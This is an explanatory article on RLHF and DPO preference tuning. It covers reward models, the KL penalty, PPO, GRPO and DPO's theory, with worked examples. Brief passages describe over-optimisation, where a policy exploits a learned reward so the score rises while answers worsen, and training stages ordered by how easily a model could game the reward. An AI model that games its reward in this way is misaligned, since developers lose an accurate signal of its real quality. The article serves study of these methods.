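# RLHF and DPO as ongoing tuning of a model's responses

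## What preference tuning is and why it is repeated

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgments about which of two responses is better. Its two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the judgments, without a separate scoring model. Developers use both methods, usually more than once, to shape qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tone.

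Suppose a user writes that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives two possible answers. One tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress, then suggests one quick run-through and a point or two for the audience to remember. A person reads both and picks the warmer one. Tuning on that choice should make the model more likely to give the warmer answer to this prompt and less likely to give the blunt one. Developers also hope the change carries over to prompts that nobody labelled, so that someone nervous about a job interview gets a similar reply. One choice provides little evidence, so developers collect tens of thousands of them, sometimes a million.

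### The model before and during tuning

A model goes through two earlier kinds of training before preference tuning. In the first, pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Static Models* that the resulting model can complete text but is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. In Lambert's example, the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was asked to continue a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to discuss Florida's governor, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had full post-training (the training that follows pretraining), answered in two sentences.

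The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to prompts token by token. This teaches the question-and-answer format, but it only gives the model examples to imitate. Preference tuning adds a contrast with worse responses and is based on judgments of whole responses.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers call the model being tuned the *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, with the preferred one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". "Chosen" is relative to the other response, and Lambert notes that the model can still learn from a pair in which both are wrong.

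Before tuning starts, developers save a fixed copy of the model, called the *reference model*, which is usually the version produced by SFT. Tuning then penalises the policy for moving away from this copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced DPO, gives two reasons for the penalty. Learned scores are accurate only for responses similar to those they were learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

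### From choices to scores

Most preference tuning turns choices into scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single number, its reward r, and predicts how often people will choose response A over response B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, people should choose A 50% of the time. If A's reward is 1 higher, they should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is 3 higher, 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to both doesn't change it, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. For the same reason, comparing responses to one prompt doesn't determine how their rewards relate to the rewards for another prompt.

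To learn the rewards from data, developers train a *reward model*, typically a language model with an added layer that produces one number for each response. Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower. In the second case, training does more to raise the chosen response's score relative to the other. DPO uses the same formula but computes the scores from the policy's own probabilities.

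*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares these scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts who will win. Like Elo, the formula assumes that every response has one underlying strength, regardless of who is judging or which response it is compared with. Preferences therefore never form a cycle. If people usually prefer A to B and B to C, then A's reward exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, so the formula has to predict that they usually prefer A to C. If each of the first two preferences holds 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, then the gap between A and C is 2, and the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 88% of the time.

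A group can break this assumption even when each person in it is consistent. For example, three judges might rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce those majorities. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair, as if the judges were indifferent, when the real majorities are 67%.

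Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences rather than a law of nature, and researchers sometimes adjust it. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a judge answers at random, because people make mistakes no matter how large the difference in quality. With that adjustment, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the higher-reward option cannot exceed 95%, and a reward gap of 3 gives about 91%.

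### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Developers also measure the distance between the policy and the reference model, using the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler). For each response, they take the natural logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by how often the policy gives each response. It is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

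Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one of them warm, and the reference model gives each half the time. If tuning raises the warm answer to 80%, the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. At 99% it is 0.64 nats. Raising an answer from 1% to 50% adds the same 49 percentage points as raising one from 50% to 99%, but the divergence is 1.61 nats. A penalty on KL divergence therefore discourages making a very rare answer common much more than it discourages making a common answer more frequent.

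Real prompts have too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that the divergence typically stayed under 100 nats. The Greek letter beta (β) denotes the strength of the penalty, and a small β allows large changes.

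### Why one round is rarely enough

In practice, tuning runs as a loop. Developers sample responses from the current model, collect labels on pairs of them, update the model, release it, and sample again from the new version. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes such a cycle for agents that carry out people's instructions, in which researchers deploy the agent, collect feedback, update the reward model, train a new agent against it, evaluate, and repeat. They ran the cycle twice on a single task, building a tower, and began with 55,000 recorded episodes.

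The main reason to repeat the loop is that tuning makes the labels it relies on out of date. A reward model learns from an earlier policy's responses, few of which were very good. Tuning then moves the policy towards high-scoring responses, where the reward model has seen the fewest examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that scores in this region stop matching human preferences, and that new labels on the updated policy's responses can make them match again. Developers who keep optimising against the old scores risk over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

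Fresh labels help, but they do not make responses easier to judge, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Bai and colleagues tested their final reward model on three sets of held-out comparisons. Its choice matched the human one 74% of the time on responses from their early models, 70% on responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% on responses from the repeatedly tuned models.

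Preference tuning is also repeated for reasons unrelated to the model. Users arrive with new kinds of prompts, and people's preference between the same two responses may change, which is known as preference drift. But repeating the tuning is expensive. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with much of the early material thrown away, and puts one smaller contract at around $500,000.

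*Offline* tuning trains the model on one fixed set of labels. *Iterative* tuning works in rounds, with new labels each round. *Online* tuning updates the model after every small batch of labels. Developers who work in rounds often keep their old data. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Meta started with 1.5 million openly available comparisons for its Llama 2 models and kept them in the training data throughout.

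Preference data are also classified by which model generated the responses. *On-policy* responses are sampled from the current policy, while *off-policy* responses come from an older or different model. Reinforcement learning researchers use "on-policy" strictly, for data from the very latest version of the model. Lambert observes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for responses from the current family of models. In basic offline DPO, both responses in each pair come from the reference model, which is also the policy's starting point. Under the strict definition, these data are on-policy when training begins and off-policy after the first update.

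### From Atari games to chatbots

The method predates chatbots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used it to train agents in Atari games and simulated robotics. Contractors watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The tuning was online, meaning that the agent kept practising while people compared clips and the reward model learned from the comparisons. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Collecting feedback during training also kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

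Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The datasets were small by later standards, with about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the comparison and reinforcement learning steps could be repeated continuously, but most of their comparisons came from models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

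Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from their best current models, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. They called this "iterated online RLHF", although by the definitions above it is iterative tuning, since each round produced a new model. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one tuned on a fixed dataset, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. So the team ran a second test of two models trained with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each, one using only early data and the other an even mixture of early and later data. Crowdworkers again preferred the model trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that where the responses came from mattered, not just how many there were.

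DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, greatly reduced the computation needed for offline tuning. It tunes a model on a fixed set of preference pairs without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. On models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or beat RLHF at summarising, single-turn dialogue and controlling sentiment. Lambert recalls that the first influential DPO models appeared some months later, late in the year, once developers had found that the method needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training).

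### Where preference tuning sits now

Preference tuning was once the main part of post-training and is now one of several stages. Much of the recent growth has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the response, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes this and RLHF as the same kind of optimisation with different sources of reward. Unlike the program, a reward model doesn't need a right answer to check against, so it can score any response of the kind it covers, including open-ended conversation. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a third source of reward, in which a language model grades a response against a list of explicit criteria.

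According to *WildTrace* (2026), current training recipes usually combine supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained in that order, with verifiable rewards in the last stage, and reports gains at each stage. The stages use very different amounts of data. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

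*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes eight training stages that begin with supervised fine-tuning, continue through reasoning, coding and tool use, and end with preference tuning through RLHF. The researchers ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could game the reward, and they put RLHF last because they considered a preference score on open-ended writing the easiest to game. On Arena-Hard v2, which measures how often a model's responses win comparisons, the RLHF stage raised the win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer built from the same pretrained model, scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%.

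Some developers leave RLHF out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that one such model didn't need a reward model, which would only have added noise, because a program could check the answer to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data. Developers no longer have that option once the prompts include a request like the panicking presenter's, because no program can check the answer.

The labels increasingly come from other models. Chang and colleagues commissioned no new human annotation, and some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3's chat version came from GPT models acting as judges. People still supply some labels. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 mentions paid workers who help improve the company's models through "preference selection". Lambert reports that leading models go through many rounds of training, but their developers do not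 publish the details, and the balance between human and AI labels in them is unknown.

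## How RLHF changes a model's responses

Once the reward model is trained, RLHF changes the policy in many small steps. At each step, the policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes the better-scoring responses more likely and the worse-scoring ones less likely.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model's loss on one preference pair is

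loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the previous section in its usual notation. Each training step pushes the two scores apart, with a strength equal to the probability that the model gave to the choice the person didn't make. If the chosen response already scores 1 higher, that strength is 0.27. If it scores 1 lower, the strength is 0.73. Pairs that the model already predicts confidently therefore have little effect.

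Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved this by training on all the pairs for a prompt at once, which also took less computation because the model processed each response only once. They also shifted the reward model's scores so that answers written by people averaged 0.

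The basic loss doesn't account for how strongly someone preferred the chosen response. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the loss that required a larger gap in scores when the preference was strong. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its improvements were diminishing.

### The objective and its optimum

Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y to a prompt, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

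E[r(y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, developers can also subtract the penalty from each response's reward. The penalised reward is

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and the objective is the average of R. A response loses reward as the policy makes it more common than it was in the reference model, and gains reward as the policy makes it rarer.

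This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Moving r inside the logarithm turns the objective into

−β E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)))]

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution, but its values don't add up to 1. Let Z be their sum over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then −β KL(π, π*) + β log Z. The policy affects only the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising responses, derives the same formula using calculus and proves that this optimum is unique.

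The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the presenter's prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, from bluntest to warmest, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. With β = 0.25, they are 1, 55 and 2,981.

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.25 |
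|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.027 |
| C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.972 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | 0 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

With β = 1, the policy still gives all three responses fairly often. With β = 0.25, it gives C almost every time. Moving from the reference model to the β = 1 policy raises the average reward by 0.65 and the KL divergence from the reference by 0.32 nats. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the reward by another 0.62 and the divergence by another 1.15 nats.

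A reward gap of 2 corresponds to odds of 7.4 to 1 that a person prefers C to A. With β = 1, tuning multiplies the ratio of C's probability to A's by those odds, from 0.4 to about 3. With β = 0.25, it multiplies the ratio by the fourth power of the odds. A small β can therefore make the model nearly always give a response that people only moderately prefer.

With β = 1, B's probability falls slightly, from 0.30 to 0.29, even though its reward is above the reference model's average of 0.70. A response becomes more common only if its reward is above β log Z, which is 1.03 here. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) uses the fact that β log Z is also the highest value the objective can reach. Any other policy falls short of it by β times its KL divergence from π*, a standard result that appears in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025). For example,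 a policy that always gives C gets the maximum reward of 2, but its KL penalty is log 5, or 1.61. It therefore scores 0.39, which is lower than the untuned reference model's score of 0.70.

Adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because the number cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. So it doesn't matter that preference pairs leave each prompt's overall level of reward undetermined. The spread of the rewards does matter, because the formula contains only r/β, and doubling every reward therefore has the same effect as halving β. If a new round of labels produces a reward model with more widely spread scores, keeping the old β effectively weakens the penalty.

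Rare responses need a larger reward to become common. For a response to become as likely as one that is a billion times more common in the reference model, its reward has to be higher by β log(1,000,000,000), or 20.7β. This gap is 20.7 when β = 1, but only 2.1 when β = 0.1, the default in the DPO experiments by Rafailov and colleagues.

### The policy gradient

Developers sample responses from the model and use them to compute the *policy gradient*, an estimate of which change to the model's parameters would raise the average reward fastest. They can't set the probabilities directly from the formula, because Z is a sum over every possible response. They also can't differentiate through the text, because it consists of separate tokens with no smooth path between them.

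For a fixed set of rewards, the average is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all responses. Its gradient is the sum of R(y)∇π(y), where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to the parameters. Since ∇π(y) equals π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient is

E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

The gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so developers can estimate it from a sample. For each sampled response, they work out which parameter change would make it more likely and weight that change by the response's penalised reward R. The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so the update affects the probability of every token in the response. R also depends on the policy, but that dependence adds nothing to the gradient on average.

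Using the raw reward as the weight makes the updates very noisy. If the rewards in the example were 10, 11 and 12, the optimum would be the same, but every sampled response would get a large positive weight. The policy would sample A, the worst response, half the time, and each time the update would make A more likely. A's probability would fall only because B and C got somewhat larger weights when sampled, and that effect might take many samples to show.

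To reduce the noise, developers subtract a *baseline*, b, from the reward:

E[(R(y) − b) ∇log π(y)]

The difference R − b estimates the *advantage*, or how much better a response is than expected. If the baseline is the average reward, at the start of training A has an advantage of −0.7, B has 0.3 and C has 1.3. Sampling A now immediately makes it less likely. Subtracting b doesn't change the gradient on average. The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(y) is zero, and so is b times that average. This works for any baseline that doesn't depend on which response the policy gave.

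With β = 1, B becomes more likely at first, then less likely as C takes over. C's penalty grows as it becomes more common, while A's penalised reward rises as it becomes rarer. At the optimum, all three have a penalised reward of 1.03, so every advantage is zero and the policy stops changing.

Real training may not reach this point. The formula assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response independently, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Making the warm answer more likely for the presenter also changes the answers to other prompts, which lets tuning generalise but also causes side effects. The policy gradient also learns only from responses that the policy gives. C comes up in one sample out of five, so the optimiser finds it quickly. A one-in-a-billion response will almost certainly never come up, even if the formula would make it common.

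### Clipping in PPO

Generating responses is expensive, so developers would like to take several training steps with each batch. But after the first step, the policy is no longer the one that produced the responses. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π(y) / π_old(y), where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. For a response with advantage A, PPO maximises

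min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. A common choice is ε = 0.2. C has a positive advantage and starts at 0.20, so raising its probability above 0.24 brings no further gain in the objective until the next batch. A has a negative advantage and starts at 0.50, so lowering its probability below 0.40 brings no further gain. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two terms, clipping doesn't apply when an update moves a probability the wrong way. If C's probability drops to 0.15, the gradient still pushes it back up.

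*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman et al., 2017) tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 is a random policy and 1 is the best result on each task. With ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, it was −0.39, because training on one task left the policy much worse than random. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping scored 0.74. That penalty measured distance from the previous batch's policy, so the result doesn't show that clipping can replace RLHF's penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Clipping limits each update, but the policy can still move far from the reference model over many updates.

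For language models, developers usually apply the clipping to each token separately, which only very loosely limits how much the probability of a whole response can change. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 20% more likely, the response becomes about 83 million times more likely. A clipped token also contributes nothing to that training step, which can stop a model from learning rare but important tokens. Lambert describes a later method, Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO), that instead limits the weight on each token's update, so every token still contributes.

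PPO gets its baseline from a *value model*, usually another copy of the language model, which predicts the final reward from the part of the response written so far. The reward model scores only the finished response, so without a value model all the tokens would share the same credit. With one, if the predicted reward goes up after a sentence that acknowledges the presenter's stress, the tokens in that sentence get a positive advantage. But the value model has to be trained during the process, and it takes up memory in addition to the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues started theirs from a copy of the reward model.

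### Comparing responses in GRPO

*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does without a value model. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that model is typically as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

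Suppose the policy responds to the presenter's prompt four times, with A, A, B and C. Their rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 2, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Each A gets an advantage of −0.90, B gets 0.30 and C gets 1.51. GRPO then applies the same clipping as PPO, using the same advantage for every token in a response. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term instead of subtracting it from the rewards.

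If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. In a setting where responses either solve a problem or don't, *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) handles this by collecting samples with non-zero advantages until there are enough for an update. The problem is less common in RLHF because a reward model rarely gives two different responses exactly the same score.

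Dividing by the standard deviation creates a different problem there. If the four rewards were 0, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the advantages would be the same as before. Differences that small may just be error in the reward model, but GRPO gives them as much weight as large ones. The KL penalty isn't divided by the standard deviation, so it is also weaker relative to the rewards on prompts where the responses score almost the same.

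One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division, so small differences in reward produce small updates. Apart from a constant factor, its advantages match those of REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a method whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the others. Lambert notes the drawback that, in tasks with right and wrong answers, leaving out the division gives less weight to hard problems that only a few of the sampled responses solve.

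Standard GRPO also averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so each token in a long response counts for less than each token in a short one, and a long bad answer is discouraged less per token than a short bad answer. *OR Else* (2026) recounts that researchers have found a bias in GRPO that can favour longer responses and have proposed a corrected version. Its own method keeps the group comparison but replaces clipping with a different way of limiting updates.

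### Scoring responses that nobody labelled

The reward model lets developers train on far more responses than people could compare. Ouyang and colleagues needed no human labels for the prompts they used in reinforcement learning, because the reward model could immediately score whatever the policy wrote.

Those scores are extrapolations, because the loss fits the score gaps between responses that people compared, and the score of any other response depends on how the reward model generalises from them. To test how well reward models generalise to new judges, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new labelers' choices, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. This drop is smaller than the one Bai and colleagues saw on responses from repeatedly tuned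 models.

People also disagree about which response is better, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. The labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. At that rate, a model that always picked the more popular response would match an individual labeler's choice between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in some comparisons or spread across all of them. A reward model with 72% accuracy is therefore only 1 to 12 percentage points below the best possible score.

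But the reward model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on the high-scoring responses that tuning favours, and the optimum magnifies any error in their scores. If the reward model scores a response 1 point too high, its probability relative to the others is 2.7 times too large with β = 1 and 55 times too large with β = 0.25. A later section covers the case where C has the wrong score.

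Developers usually cap the length of responses during training, so some stop mid-sentence. The reward model learned from finished answers, and Lambert warns that its scores for unfinished ones are unpredictable. Developers therefore usually score only the responses that end properly and give the rest a fixed penalty.

### Combining several rewards

A single reward model rarely covers everything that developers care about, so they often add several signals together, each with a weight:

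r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

In the formula for the optimum, each signal becomes a separate multiplier, exp(wr/β). Suppose developers want short answers as well as warm ones, and a program gives 1 to A and B for staying under a word limit and 0 to C for exceeding it. They keep the original reward at a weight of 1 and set β = 1. If the length check has a weight of 0.5, C is still the most common response, at 41%, and B is at 37%. If its weight is 1, B becomes the most common, at 44%, and C drops to 29%. At that weight, B and C have the same total reward, so they keep the 3-to-2 ratio from the reference model, whatever the value of β.

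Each weight's effect depends on how widely its signal varies. If developers retrain the preference reward model and its scores become 0, 2 and 4, C rises from 29% to 60% with the weights unchanged. Adding a new signal can also weaken the influence of existing signals, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which a later section covers.

Developers can also use different rewards for different prompts. For example, DeepSeek used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1. The proportion of each kind of prompt works much like a weight on the corresponding reward.

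Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. They added a weighted term to the objective, separate from the reward, that trained the policy to predict ordinary pretraining text. Test performance then fell much less, and labelers liked the resulting models about as much as those trained without the term.

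## How DPO changes a model's responses

RLHF starts with rewards and looks for the policy that is best for them. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy so that it gives the rewards for which a given policy would be best.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

For a reward r, the optimal policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

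Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z

In the presenter's example with β = 1, the logarithms of the probability ratios for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Adding β log Z, which is 1.03, to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

Nobody can compute Z for a real prompt, but it is the same for all responses to that prompt. When the expression for r replaces both rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, which contains only their difference, β log Z cancels:

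P(C preferred to A) = σ(β log(π*(C)/π_ref(C)) − β log(π*(A)/π_ref(A)))

In the example, the difference is 0.97 − (−1.03) = 2, so the formula predicts that 88% of people prefer C to A, just as the rewards do.

This expresses people's choices in terms of the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues then put the policy being trained, π, in place of π* and fitted it to the labels in the same way as a reward model, by minimising

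loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)))

A response's *implicit reward* is β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is positive if the policy is more likely than the reference model to give the response. The *margin* of a pair is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Since the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, every margin starts at 0 and the loss on every pair starts at log 2, or about 0.69.

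A DPO training step needs only the probabilities of two existing responses under two models, so the loss can be differentiated directly, without a policy gradient.

### What each update does

Each step moves the parameters in the direction

β σ(r̂_rejected − r̂_chosen) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The part in square brackets is the change that most increases the chosen response's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. The σ term sets the weight of the pair. As in reward-model training, it is the probability given to the choice the person didn't make. It starts at 0.5 for every pair and is largest for pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when they left this weight out.

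When people disagree about a pair, the updates eventually balance. Suppose 88 out of 100 people prefer C to A. At a margin of 2, each of the 88 labels has a weight of 0.12 and each of the 12 opposing labels has a weight of 0.88, so the two groups cancel out. The labels thus determine the margin, and β determines how much the probabilities must change to reach it. For a margin of 2, the ratio of C's probability to A's must grow by a factor of 7.4 with β = 1, and by a factor of 485 million with β = 0.1.

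A pair can have a positive margin while the policy still gives the rejected response more often. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the two become equally likely only when the margin reaches 0.69. By then the loss has fallen to 0.41 and the pair's weight to 0.33. Long responses can differ in log-probability by far more. If the rejected response starts 50 nats ahead, the weight drops below 0.01 before the two become equally likely.

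In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use a measure called "contextual preference accuracy", which is how often the preferred response is more likely, relative to the other response, under the policy than under the reference model. They warn that a high value doesn't establish that the model's answers have improved.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

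The claim that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy rests on the assumptions that the Bradley-Terry model describes people's preferences, that the policy is flexible enough to represent the optimum, that the labelled responses cover everything the policy might produce, and that the number of labels is unlimited.

The Bradley-Terry premise can fail even when people's preferences never form a cycle. Suppose 73% of people prefer C to B, 73% prefer B to A, and 73% prefer C to A. The first two preferences imply a reward gap of 2 between C and A, but the third implies a gap of 1. If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards predict 66%, 66% and 80%. Wills and colleagues measure this kind of inconsistency by adding up the log-odds of the preferences around each triangle of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when some set of rewards fits the preferences.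 Wills and colleagues also prove that a larger model can remove the error due to limited capacity but not the error due to this inconsistency.

In this case the fit also depends on which pairs people compared. The reward gap between C and A comes out near 1 if nearly all the comparisons are between those two, and near 2 if almost none are. With β = 1, DPO then multiplies the ratio of C's probability to A's by between 2.7 and 7.4, even though nobody's preferences have changed. RLHF's reward model normally uses the same formula and has the same error. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) notes that the two methods' optima coincide under broader conditions than a perfect Bradley-Terry fit. So when only this premise fails, both methods can produce the same flawed policy.

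RLHF and DPO lead to different policies when the model is too inflexible to match the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every set of Bradley-Terry rewards has a matching probability distribution over responses. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result for models that generate text token by token. But neither proof shows that a model with a fixed number of parameters can reach that distribution.

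*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose rewards are spaced like those of A, B and C. The reference model gives each response a third of the time. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to 1, exp(θ) and exp(−θ), so it can raise B relative to A only by lowering C. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and B. With β = 1, DPO fits them by setting θ close to 1, and the policy then gives B about 67% of the time and C, the best response, 9%. The average reward falls from 1 to 0.85.

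RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ close to −1 instead, giving C about two-thirds of the time and raising the average reward to 1.42. DPO would also have moved in the right direction if most of the comparisons had been between B and C. The example has unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and every response is common in the reference model, so DPO's failure comes from the policy's limits and the mix of comparisons.

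Gopalan and colleagues show that, of the rewards the policy can express, DPO in general finds those that best predict the labels, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Their method, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number to the implicit reward of each labelled response. These numbers account for the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and a penalty restricts them to adjustments that would not change RLHF's solution. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. It answered 25% correctly before tuning, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The theory behind AuxDPO assumes a β large enough to keep the policy close to the reference model, so its guarantees may not hold at the small values that developers often use.

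RLHF doesn't always come out ahead, because its reward model can also be too inflexible. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compared the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation:

| | The policy can represent the optimum | The policy cannot |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model can represent the true reward | Same result | RLHF is at least as good |
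| The reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can be better |

Online DPO can beat both methods in some cases where both models are too limited. It doesn't reliably help when only the policy is.

Shi and colleagues also ran small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. RLHF beat online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model.

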